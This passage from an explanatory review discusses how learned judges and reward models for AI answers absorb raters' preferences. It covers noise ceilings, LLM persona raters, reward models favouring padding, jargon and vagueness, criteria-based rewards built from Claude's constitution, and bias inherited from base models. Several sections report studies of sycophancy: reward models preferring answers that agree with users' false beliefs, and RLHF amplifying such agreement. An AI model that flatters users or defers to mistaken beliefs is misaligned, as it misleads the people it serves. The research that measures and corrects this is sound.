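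Even so, the retest helps explain why personal judges gain so little on real data. The same study trained a judge on some participants' strong preferences and tested it on other people's. This judge could read the user's stored facts but applied the same weights to everyone, and it was right 72.8% of the time. The 74% agreement on strong preferences implies that the highest possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%, so perfect personal weights could add at most about 12 points and perhaps only one. On Community Alignment, the best judge predicted about 67% of choices, which would leave room for a gain of 1 to 13 points if those raters were as consistent as these ten people. If modelling individuals added only one or two points, the gain would be easy to miss.

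PRISM also contains some accidental retests, because a few people rated the same or nearly the same item more than once. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. One participant gave an identical exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 44 cases of inconsistent scores for identical content, and judged that the person had no real preference in 25 of them. They chose these cases because the scores were inconsistent, so the 25 don't show how often people give ratings without a real preference.

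Harm ratings can also be inconsistent. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, 17% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points. Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent raters gave lower harm ratings on average, which they interpret as a systematic bias. The scale could partly explain this pattern, because someone who rates nearly every prompt close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

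People can be more consistent about other properties of AI answers than about which answer they prefer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale, then rated it again after a delay with the answers in reverse order. No rating moved by more than one point. That is a lenient standard, since a one-point move on a preference scale can turn "slightly better" into "about the same". Still, the result suggests that careless reading isn't the only cause of inconsistent preferences.

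### Personas built from descriptions

Simulated raters are appealing if real ones are inconsistent and expensive. The obvious way to simulate a person is to give a language model a description of them. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) tested this in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, using four models and several datasets in which the real person's answer was known. GPT-4 picked the right one of two options 73% of the time on PRISM and 64% on OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions. It did about as well as human annotators given the same descriptions. On 300 survey questions, GPT-4 was right 62% of the time and the annotators' majority vote was right 63% of the time.

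Dong and colleagues conclude that descriptions of people are often too sparse to predict their preferences, since knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting what they like to drink. To address this, they had the model state its confidence. On PRISM, GPT-4 was right 91% of the time when it stated high confidence, but it did so for only 120 of 991 choices.

Their results also suggest that the descriptions didn't help GPT-4 on PRISM. When the researchers cut each description down to its least important feature, GPT-4 still got 72.7% of the choices right, the same as with the full description. It was evidently predicting what most people would prefer. On the survey questions, the same cut lowered accuracy from 63% to 59%, so descriptions help with opinions.

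Chen and colleagues' finding about stated priorities suggests one reason. A persona prompt is much like a list of priorities, and even people's own lists are weak predictors of which concrete features they will reward. A simulated rater prompted to value brevity may apply that value more faithfully than a person who claims to hold it.

More recent models still differ from people in which facts about a user they treat as relevant. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, gave annotators and five language models a prompt and a fact about a user, and asked whether the fact should affect the answer. The three annotators each marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. For example, one small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. The same model became much more selective after it was trained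 on the human judgments.

The annotators in that study judged on behalf of strangers, and the users themselves might have wanted more personal answers. But participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged for themselves and still did not prefer the personalized answers. When the model had ordinary instructions for using the participants' stored facts, they preferred the personalized answer in 39% of comparisons and the plain one in 42%. When the instructions encouraged the model to use the facts wherever possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. Automatic judges chose the personalized answers substantially more often than the participants did, even though the judges could read the same stored facts.

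Simulated raters are inconsistent too. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran each model three times on a set of chatbot comparisons, and the most consistent model gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Developers can make a model give the same verdict every time by turning off random sampling. In a test on summaries, that slightly lowered agreement with human labels, whereas a majority vote over three runs raised it. Running a persona twice therefore gives a noise ceiling for that persona, but it doesn't show how consistent a person would be.

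Researchers don't always test personas against human judgments. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), some defend their simulations by showing that people can't tell simulated responses from real ones, or that experts find the simulated responses plausible. A persona could pass both tests and still prefer different answers from the person it represents.

Personas can be useful even when they are wrong, if there are human ratings to correct them. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where a developer wants a population's average rating but has human ratings only from an unrepresentative sample. One model predicts human ratings from persona ratings, and another reweights the sample to resemble the population. The developer usually computes this kind of estimate by taking the average prediction for the population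 and adding the weighted average difference between the sample's human ratings and their predicted values. If the average prediction is 7.0 and the human ratings are, on weighted average, 0.8 below their predicted values, the estimate is 6.2.

The estimate is valid if either model is good enough, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. But it corrects a population average. To learn what one person prefers, a developer would need to correct the persona's errors on individual answers, which requires ratings from that person.

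### When one kind of model supplies both rater and judges

The experiment with fourteen personas has the circularity mentioned earlier. If the personas and rubric judges share a habit that people lack, such as giving extra credit for headings, that habit raises the aggregator's R² without making it better at predicting people's ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 0.60 of the variance in a persona's scores comes from preferences that a real person of that kind would share, 0.20 from a habit of language models, and 0.20 from noise. The aggregator captures 0.40 of the 0.60 and all of the habit, so its R² on the persona is 0.60. The real person's scores contain the same 0.60 of preference, but the other 0.40 is personal taste and noise unrelated to the habit. On this person, the aggregator misses 0.20 of the preference and all of the other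 0.40, and applying the habit adds 0.20 of error, so its R² is 0.20. An aggregator that had never learned the habit would have an R² of 0.40 on both.

Using another company's model for the personas may not solve the problem. In the relevance study, Zhang, Liu and August measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.60 between the language models, which came from five companies, and 0.43 between the human annotators, but only 0.30 between models and humans. A developer who checked one model's judgments against another's would therefore find more agreement than a check against human judgments would show.

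In the same study, the models that most often mentioned facts about the user in their own answers also tended to reward such mentions most when judging. With only five models, this result is tentative, but it suggests that when models write, rate and judge the answers, the same tendency can affect all three steps.

Personas may also resemble one another more than people do. By the earlier estimates, the fourteen personas shared about 81% of their variance, while the 36 people who rated advertisements in chatbot answers shared about 30%. The tasks were very different, so this is weak evidence. If it holds for ratings of AI answers in general, experiments with personas will overstate how well a shared judge works for real people.

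Simulated raters can still serve as positive controls, because a persona with a planted taste doesn't have to resemble a real person. The objection applies to claims about how well the judge would predict a person, or how many scores it would need to do so. For the fourteen-persona study, a modest amount of human data would resolve much of this uncertainty. The team could recruit a few people who fit the personas' descriptions, such as students and professors, have them score the 400 test answers, and measure the existing aggregators' R² on those scores. If some of them scored the answers twice, the same data would also give the noise ceiling.

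## The case that judges absorb unwanted preferences

A judge that recovers little about one rater's preferences can still learn a lot that nobody wanted it to. Training adjusts the judge to predict the rater's scores from any feature of an answer that helps. As *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out, a preference label records which answer the rater preferred but not why.

Suppose a rater always picks the more informative of two answers, and this answer is also the longer one in 80 of 100 pairs. A judge that used only length would correctly predict 80 of the 100 choices. Length is much easier to detect than information, so a trained judge will probably rely on both. This does little harm on ordinary pairs, but it becomes a problem when a developer trains a language model against the judge, because the model can easily raise its reward by padding its answers.

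The stray brackets in LoRe's data were an extreme case. No rater cared about them, but they revealed every choice, and Eldagla and colleagues found that all of the judge's learned directions converged on the one that detected the brackets. Most such features are harder to spot. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that developers lack a clear understanding of what their feedback data encode. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, they extract the features automatically and find that a few human-interpretable features account for most of the preference signal across seven datasets.

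### Who decides that a preference is unwanted

A rater may object to one of their own preferences after reflecting on it. The developer and the people affected may also object to some of the rater's preferences, though not always the same ones.

It is hard to say which preferences a rater would disown, and the preference for longer answers is an example. Chen and colleagues compared PRISM participants' ratings of answers to the same prompt. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, the strongest association among the twelve text features they measured. Lists and headings were associated with ratings 1.9 points higher, and refusals or disclaimers with ratings 2.1 points lower. The survey of participants' priorities did not ask about any of these features.

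Many participants would probably endorse their preference for longer answers. In their written comments, at least 24% asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. The median answer had only 57 words, so a longer one was often more complete. But participants also perceived longer answers as more factual, while the density of names and numbers had almost no relation to how factual an answer seemed to them. A rater who realised that they had mistaken length for accuracy might well want the judge to ignore length.

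Raters, developers and the people affected by an output can disagree about refusals and disclaimers. A rater may find disclaimers annoying even on reflection, while the developer may want to keep them on medical questions, and so may a patient whose relative acts on the answer. People described by a stereotype may object to it even if neither the rater nor the developer noticed it. The developer's approval doesn't settle whether a preference is unwanted, since flattery may be good for business if flattered users come back.

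Researchers who test judges for "bias" mostly avoid this question by choosing a standard in advance. Some compare the judge with what other people prefer, and others compare it with a known correct answer. They rarely ask the raters who supplied the training labels whether they stand by their choices.

### Length, structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested judges on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature, using 100 questions per feature. For each question, a language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, for example by padding the answer, then rewrote the result to remove the feature, so that both versions had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair. For vagueness, where the questions were technical, three of the researchers judged the pairs.

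The researchers tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork's public preference data:

| Feature | Reward models preferring the exaggerated version | People preferring it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Far fewer |
| Lists and other structure | 89.5% | About the same |
| Flattery | Slightly fewer than people | About 50% |

The reward models therefore had a much stronger preference than people did for padding, jargon and vagueness, but not for structure or flattery. Three language models that the researchers prompted to choose the better answer (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro) did favor flattery more than people did, picking the flattering version 75–85% of the time. This matters for the aggregator in the persona study because its rubric judges are also prompted language models.

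The paper also reports that the reward models disagreed with the majority of the three people on 40.6% of flattery pairs. That figure is hard to interpret because the three people agreed with one another on flattery about as often as if they had voted at random, so the majority verdict on a given pair was mostly noise. The overall percentages in the table are more reliable because noise largely averages out of them.

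To find where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one of the two answers had a list-like structure, the label favored it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

A modest preference in the labels can become a much stronger one in the judge's verdicts. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a 65.5% preference for structured answers corresponds to a reward gap of 0.64. A judge that has learned this gap perfectly will rank the structured answer first every time two answers are otherwise equal, because it ranks answers by reward.

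The skew in the labels doesn't prove that the labels caused the judge's preferences, since structured answers may also have been better in other ways. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. For each feature, the researchers added between 500 and 1,000 pairs in which they had rewritten the losing answer to exaggerate that feature, then trained the reward models further. The models' preference for the exaggerated version fell by 15 percentage points for padding, 26 for jargon and 30 for vagueness. A small number of labels can therefore change what a judge rewards, and we should expect that labels can also introduce unwanted preferences.

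### Which biases persist in newer reward models

Developers have known about some of these problems for years. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examines how far developers have fixed them. It tests four recent reward models and an older one based on the language model DeBERTa, mostly on questions with known answers.

To test for a preference for length, they used school mathematics problems and compared a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a correct one padded to more than twice the length. DeBERTa picked the correct answer more often when it was padded. Several of the newer models picked it less often, and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

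*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that such fixes often go wrong because unwanted features correlate with quality and with one another. It cites an experiment in which two ways of suppressing length lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

All five reward models also penalised uncertainty. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, the models scored the confident one higher.

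To test for agreement with users, the researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion. They then added the user's own suggestion to the prompt:

| Reward model | Prefers a wrong answer the user suggested | Prefers a correct answer the user suggested |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, on Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
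| Skywork, on Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |
| Allen AI, on Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |

The Allen AI model is the clearest case of deference, since it nearly always agrees with users who are right and also agrees more than half the time with users who are wrong. DeBERTa's 63% is less clear evidence of deference because even correct suggestions reduced its accuracy on these questions from 100% to 60%, so suggestions of any kind seem to have disrupted its scoring.

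Fein and colleagues reduced a reward model's biases about length and uncertainty by removing a single direction from its internal activations. This didn't work for deference to mistaken users, which they couldn't reduce without also reducing agreement with correct users or causing other problems.

### When raters' choices reward agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when raters' choices will lead a reward model to favor agreement with a user's false belief. The pairs that matter are mixed ones, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If p is the probability that raters pick the agreeing answer in a mixed pair, the deciding quantity is

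B = average of ln(p / (1 − p)) over mixed pairs

with each answer counted according to how often the language model writes it. If raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule and there are enough of them, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when B is positive.

It isn't enough for raters to pick the agreeing answer most of the time. Suppose a user is sure that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, and the language model can write one agreeing answer or any of five equally likely corrections. Four corrections are blunt, and raters prefer the agreeing answer to each of them 70% of the time. The fifth is tactful and convincing, and raters hardly ever reject it:

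| Raters pick agreement over the tactful correction | Agreeing choices overall | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 56.4% | −0.10 |
| 5% of the time | 57.0% | +0.09 |

Most choices favor agreement in both rows, but the reward model favors it on average only in the second. The logarithm heavily weights the rare cases in which raters are nearly unanimous.

What the language model learns depends on how hard the developer trains it. In an idealised version of RLHF, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β measures the training pressure. If raters prefer agreement to every correction 60% of the time, a language model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 60% of the time at β = 1 and 77% of the time at β = 3. In the second row of the table, however, β = 1 would reduce agreement from 50% to 19%, because the tactful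 correction has such a high reward. The sign of B therefore determines whether agreement rises or falls only when training is light.

Shapira and colleagues tested the later steps on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts a right one. For each question, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several candidate answers produced more agreement as the number of candidates grew, while on the rest it produced less.

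This is good evidence that rewards can push a language model towards agreement, but it doesn't show that raters were the cause. The experiment did not measure raters' choices on mixed pairs, and a reward model that can't identify the correct answer could also reward agreement.

The same paper conjectures that raters reward agreement with a false belief partly because they hold it themselves. If so, the effect should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also scores the answers, as in PRISM. A judge trained on one person's ratings of their own conversations would be especially prone to learning this preference for agreement.

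### A rater's passing state

Raters also get tired and upset. A tired rater who sometimes chooses at random does limited damage. If a fifth of the choices are coin tosses, a 70% preference becomes 66%, so the judge learns a smaller reward gap but still ranks the outputs in the right order.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that a rater's state can also push choices in one direction. They suggest that people under sustained strain may prefer answers that offer immediate comfort over ones that ask questions or suggest practical help. Suppose strained raters make 20% of the choices, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the comforting answer. Choices that would otherwise split evenly then favor the comforting answer 53% to 47%, which gives it a reward advantage of 0.12.

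Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the 53% more precisely. Shared working conditions might also make raters' errors correlate. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

A judge trained on one person could be affected more. If that person did all the scoring during a bad week, the full 15-point shift would enter the data, and the reward advantage would be 0.62. The same person might no longer endorse those choices a month later.

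All of this is argument so far, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do not claim direct evidence that preference raters' states changed their choices. They chose the numbers for illustration, and their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labeling. Their planned pilot study would test whether they can reliably measure comforting language in public models' answers, so it can't show whether strain affects raters.

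*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labeled the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 in the first batch to 1.7–1.9 in the sixth and seventh, rising consistently for two of the three. That looks like fatigue, but fatigue doesn't necessarily bias ratings in any particular direction. If two answers appear in random order, a rater who keeps clicking the left one adds noise but no preference for any kind of answer.

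Ghafouri and colleagues provide better evidence that errors don't always cancel. When they removed the least consistent raters from a set of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts and the average rating moved by 13.2 points out of 100. But the raters they removed may also have had different views about harm. To isolate the effect of a temporary state such as tiredness, researchers would need the same people to score the same answers when rested and when tired, and nobody seems to have done this for preferences.

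### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a judge's preferences don't come from raters. A reward model starts out as a language model, called its base model, which has already learned from large amounts of text.

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used questions that call for a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and computed the reward for every word or word fragment in a reward model's vocabulary. In earlier work, they had compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data. The one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest rewards to variants of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom".

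The new study tested ten leading reward models on 54 questions, with word lists that psychologists use for two groups of values. "Agency" covers individual achievement, with words like "success" and "skills", and "communion" covers relationships, with words like "love" and "friends". Reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern flipped when the question asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the models really differ in values. The researchers found the same pattern in the probabilities that the Gemma and Llama language models assigned to the words before any reward-model training.

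Then they trained their own reward models on Gemma and Llama, with identical data and settings. On Skywork's roughly 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through and never closed. Runs on 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another dataset suggested that about 100,000 or more are needed to mitigate the difference.

Even that may not be enough for other base models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. A large gap remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. Those researchers used a training method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also preserve its values.

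The median person in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, and no individual will supply 100,000. A reward model trained from scratch on one person's choices would therefore probably keep most of the preferences it inherited.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. Scoring single words is very different from judging full answers, where accuracy and clarity may usually outweigh a slight preference for "freedom" over "love". The concern is that a judge meant to represent a rater has preferences the rater did not supply, even if those preferences are unobjectionable in themselves.

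### Telling the rater's influence from the base model's

Two comparisons can separate these sources. If a researcher trains judges on the same scores but with different base models, any systematic difference comes from the base models. If the base model stays the same and the scores change, the difference comes from the scores. Here is an invented example, in which each number is the average reward advantage of a flattering answer over a plain version of it, after putting the judges' rewards on a common scale:

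| | Scores from rater A | Scores from rater B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model 1 | +0.9 | +0.3 |
| Base model 2 | +0.5 | −0.1 |

Changing the rater moves the result by 0.6, and changing the base model moves it by 0.4. If a researcher had trained only the judge in the top right cell, rater B would have seemed to mildly prefer flattery.

The results from Fein and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison. Skywork's two larger reward models were trained the same way on different base models, and they sided with mistaken users 24% and 31% of the time. The Skywork and Allen AI models built on Llama 8B were trained differently, and they did so 31% and 58% of the time. Training therefore seems to have mattered more than the base model for this bias. The comparison isn't clean, because the developers used different methods as well as different data, and each model was tested only on questions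 it could already answer.

An aggregator has no base model of its own, but its rubric judges do, so the equivalent test is to keep the rater's scores and use a different language model for the judges.

These comparisons would miss a preference that all base models share. Flattery could be one, given how often all three prompted language models chose it. To check, a researcher could train a judge on scores that favor the flattering and the plain version of each answer equally often. If the judge still rewarded flattery, that preference could not have come from the scores.

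## The case that limiting a judge to named criteria keeps unwanted preferences out

The reward models that favor padding or agreement read the whole text of an answer, so they can use anything in it that helps predict the labels. An aggregator's only inputs are the scores of its rubric judges. If two answers get the same ten scores, the aggregator predicts the same rating for both, whatever the rater thought of them. For example, it can't learn a rater's preference for alliteration, however many answers the rater scores, if alliteration doesn't affect the ten scores. On this view, a judge can learn only the preferences that its inputs can express, so a developer who chooses the inputs well can train on biased ratings and still get an unbiased judge.

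### How a bias in the labels reaches the judge

The best evidence comes from university admissions. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, used 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy, each of which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20. The researchers treated these scores as the true ones, then raised men's scores by b points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained models to predict the distorted scores.

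To measure a model's bias, they had language models produce a male and a female version of each application, which differed in names, pronouns, titles and details such as membership of a fraternity or sorority. The bias is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average for the female versions. For a model that predicts the distorted scores as well as its inputs allow, they prove that

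transmitted bias = baseline bias + label gap × input shift

The baseline bias is the bias the model would have if it had learned from the true scores. The label gap is the difference between the average distortion for men and for women, which is 2b here. The input shift measures how strongly the inputs reveal gender. It is the average rise in the probability, given the model's inputs, that an applicant is a man when the male version replaces the female one.

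The formula holds because the best prediction of a distorted score includes the expected distortion. If the inputs suggest that an applicant is a man with probability π, the expected distortion is bπ − b(1 − π), so the model adds more points to applications that look more male, even if gender is not one of its inputs. The proof assumes that the distortion depends only on gender and not, for instance, on the applicant's subject.

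Isley and colleagues first used text embeddings as inputs, about 1,000 numbers for each application. The input shift was 0.912, so the embeddings revealed gender almost completely. The baseline bias was −0.67, a slight advantage for women. With b = 1, the transmitted bias is therefore

−0.67 + 2 × 0.912 = 1.15 points

on a scale where most applicants score between 10 and 17. The bias they measured in the trained models matched the formula almost perfectly at every value of b.

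Isley and colleagues then replaced the embeddings with language models' scores on 396 criteria that admissions staff consider relevant. Of these, 335 concern the academic record, 39 the letters of recommendation, 14 the essays and 8 the applicant's work history. Changing "Jane" to "John" doesn't change a grade in calculus, so the two versions of an application should get the same 396 scores and the same prediction. The input shift and the baseline bias are then both zero, so the transmitted bias is zero too, however large b is. The researchers report "virtually zero bias" for the models that use these scores. They give no figure for the shift, but even a shift of 0.01 would transmit only 0.02 points at b = 1.

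### What happened to admissions

A model whose inputs leave out names will pass a name-swapping test almost by definition, so the effect on admissions is more informative. Isley and colleagues simulated admitting the 20% of applicants with the highest predicted scores. With text embeddings, the share of women fell steeply as b grew and was close to zero at b = 2.5. The true scores of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men displaced better qualified women. With the 396 criteria, the share of women stayed stable, and the admitted classes were stronger and more gender-balanced than with any other method tested.

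Another method, redaction, removes names and replaces "he" and "she" with "they" before computing the embeddings. Redaction passes the swap test perfectly, because both versions become the same text. But the redacted embeddings still contained a lot of information about gender. When a model compared a random man with a random woman, it rated the man as more likely to be male 81% of the time.

The swap test doesn't detect this kind of leak. If π averages 0.6 for the real men and 0.4 for the real women, then by the same reasoning as before, the distorted labels widen the gap between men's and women's average predictions by 2b × 0.2, or 0.4 points at b = 1. The 396 criteria could also leak this way if men and women take different courses. The paper doesn't report how well the criteria predict gender, but the stable share of women suggests any leak was small.

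The models that used only the criteria predicted the distorted scores less accurately than those using embeddings, but predicted the true scores more accurately. A developer who compared judges by their fit to the rater's scores, as nearly every study of learned judges does, would have wrongly chosen one that used embeddings.

This result depends on a nearly complete list of criteria. Isley and colleagues developed their list with the admissions staff, who already scored applications by a structured process. Raters of AI answers don't follow such a process, and the ten rubrics in the persona study probably missed much of what the personas agreed on.

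### A reward built from Claude's constitution

*From Constitutions to Control*, published in September 2026 by a group that includes all three researchers from the admissions study, applies the idea to language models. It starts from Anthropic's published constitution for its Claude models, a long document about how they should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned this into 329 criteria, which the researchers refined by repeatedly grading answers and revising unclear wording. Each criterion covers one behavior, and a higher score always means more of it. For example, overly harsh feedback and overly soft feedback are two separate criteria instead of opposite ends of one.

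Many of the criteria describe behavior that rarely came up in the experiments. The researchers kept 89 active, either because their scores varied enough between answers or because an experiment needed to adjust them.

The experiments used three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. Each model scored a set of candidate answers on the 89 criteria, then read the whole constitution and ranked the answers. The reward is a weighted sum of the 89 scores, with weights that make the rankings as probable as possible under an extension of the Bradley–Terry rule. No human raters took part, so the experiments test whether a bias in the labels reaches the judge, but not whether people's labels contain that bias.

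For the gender experiment, the prompt described a person and asked which of two jobs would suit them. Women made up at least 90% of workers in one job and at most 10% in the other. The researchers then corrupted the labels by reversing, with probability q, each one that went against the stereotype. As they raised q in steps from 0 to 1, the share of labels that favored the stereotype rose from 52–58% to 100%.

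They trained five ordinary reward models and the criteria-based reward on the corrupted labels, then used each one to choose answers for fine-tuning a language model. As q rose, the share of stereotyped recommendations increased substantially with the ordinary reward models but hardly changed with the criteria-based reward. Although the training had covered only jobs, the same difference appeared when the language models were given pairs of films, one rated more highly by men and the other by women, and made recommendations.

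One of the criteria does measure unequal treatment, but the bias didn't enter through it because the score reflects how much gender changed the answer, not in which direction. To score this criterion, a grader removes the person's name and other signs of gender from the prompt, gets a fresh answer, and checks how far the original answer differs. Suppose the fresh answer recommends dental hygienist over electrician. For a woman called Ashley, the stereotyped answer is also dental hygienist, which scores zero for unequal treatment. For a man called Michael, it is electrician, which scores high. Labels that always follow the stereotype therefore favor a low score for Ashley and a high one for Michael. These preferences cancel out, so no weight on the criterion can represent the stereotype.

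The comparison was somewhat uneven because the judges were trained on different data. The ordinary reward models were trained on 400 hiring pairs, any of which could be corrupted. The criteria-based reward was trained on 200 of those pairs and 600 uncorrupted rankings from other tasks, which may have kept its weights stable. Training every judge on the same mixture would show how much of the protection came from the criteria.

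### A visible reward for sycophancy

The same study found an unwanted preference that nobody had planted. In its sycophancy test, a user said they liked or disliked a poem or a mathematical solution, then asked the language model to rate it from 1 to 5. An early version of the criterion was based on praise, which may be deserved. The final version compares the answer with a new answer to the same request with the user's opinion removed.

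The reward fitted to Gemma's rankings gave sycophancy a positive weight, even though Gemma had made those rankings with a constitution in its prompt that discourages sycophancy. The weight was close to zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. A developer could see the problem from the sign of Gemma's weight, whereas with an ordinary reward model they would have had to suspect it and design a test for it.

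The researchers reversed it by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy and another for the opposite fault, moving away from the user's opinion to appear independent. After training with these penalties, all three language models depended much less on the user's opinion when rating texts, including arguments, which the training had left out. Some dependence remained, partly because the sycophancy scores contain errors, so even a large penalty sometimes favors the more sycophantic answer.

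Each weight gives the effect of one criterion with the other 88 scores held fixed, so a weight with the wrong sign can be misleading on its own. If sycophantic answers usually score badly for honesty too, they can have a lower total reward than independent answers even though the weight on sycophancy is positive. It therefore makes sense to compare the total rewards of the two kinds of answer as well.

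### Bad preferences that the criteria can express

Limiting a judge to named criteria does not keep out a bad preference that those criteria can express. The persona study, for example, has a rubric for conciseness. If a rater likes padding, they will rate concise answers lower. The aggregator will then learn to score answers lower the more concise they are, and nothing in the training procedure prevents this.

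Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) show in *Inverse Constitutional AI* that bad preferences can end up in a judge's criteria when the criteria are derived from preference labels. In their method, a language model proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The program merges similar principles and keeps those that best predict the choices. In one test, the researchers reversed the majority's choices in a set of human preference data and extracted principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. On new pairs, a language model that followed these principles agreed with 66% of the reversed choices, compared with 27% for a model using its ordinary judgment. A person could read the principles and delete the bad ones, but the judge will apply any that remain.

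A developer can instead fix the direction of each criterion in advance. *From Constitutions to Control* also reports a version in which desirable behaviors couldn't get negative weights and undesirable ones couldn't get positive weights. Two criteria for political argument were exempt because neither direction is right for everyone. The results were similar to those without the constraints. In the gender experiment, the criteria had already kept the bias out, so there was little left for the constraints to remove.

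For an aggregator made of curves, the equivalent rule is that no curve for a desirable quality may slope downwards. Kitch and Shah make this assumption about hotel guests and peer reviewers. If the rater likes padding, the best curve allowed for conciseness is flat, so the aggregator ignores conciseness but doesn't reward padding.

The preference can also enter through another criterion. Suppose that scores for conciseness and explanatory depth correlate at −0.6, because padded answers look thorough, and that the rater's only preference is for padding. If the weight on conciseness is held at zero, the best fit puts a positive weight on depth, which recovers 36% (0.6²) of the variance that the conciseness weight would have explained. Rewarding depth looks reasonable, so a developer who inspects the weights will probably not notice the preference for padding.

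Fixing the signs also overrules some raters unfairly. Some PRISM participants had good reason to ask for longer answers, because the ones they saw were very short. A rule that shorter is never worse would prevent a judge from learning that preference.

### Criteria that stand in for a missing one

Flattery isn't among the ten rubrics in the persona study, but an aggregator can still learn to reward it to the extent that the ten scores predict it. The admissions formula applies here too, with flattering and plain answers in place of men and women. Suppose a rater adds 2 points to every flattering answer. Suppose also that rewriting a plain answer to flatter the user changes some of its ten scores, and that the probability of flattery estimated from those scores rises from 0.45 to 0.60. A well-fitted aggregator will then add 2 × 0.15 = 0.3 points for flattery.

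The input shift of 0.15 is invented, but measuring the real one would take little work. A developer could run the rubric judges on pairs of flattering and plain answers, then train a small classifier to predict from the ten scores which answers are flattering. If the classifier does no better than chance, the aggregator has little or no way to learn the preference from any rater.

There is reason to expect some unwanted preferences to affect the scores anyway, because the rubric judges are prompted language models, and the ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favored flattery. A judge that favors an answer overall may also score it higher for clarity or helpfulness, a pattern psychologists call the halo effect.

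*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured this effect in scores for separate traits of student essays. Its measure, residual halo, is roughly how much a judge's scores for different traits move together beyond what the essays' quality explains. The median among language models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set, and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, so the language models mostly showed less halo than people but still showed some. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) follows earlier work in recommending that a judge score one criterion at a time to limit halo effects. The persona study already does this, though each of its judges still reads the whole answer. People who fill in rubrics also need safeguards, according to Lab Manager's *Rubrics to Eliminate Gender Bias in Faculty Hiring Less Objective than Thought*.

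An incomplete list of criteria can even give a judge an unwanted preference that the rater never had. This probably explains the baseline bias of −0.67 in the admissions study. The embeddings captured some relevant facts poorly, probably including past academic performance. If women were stronger in those respects, signs of gender became a useful substitute for the missing information. When Isley and colleagues added the 396 criteria to the embeddings, the bias almost disappeared.

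The same could happen to a judge of AI answers. A rater might care only about accuracy, while the list of criteria includes confidence but not truthfulness. If accurate answers tend to sound more confident, the judge will learn to reward confidence, even in wrong answers. Cleaning the labels would not help, because the rater's scores were already fair.

### Blocking a bias and losing a taste

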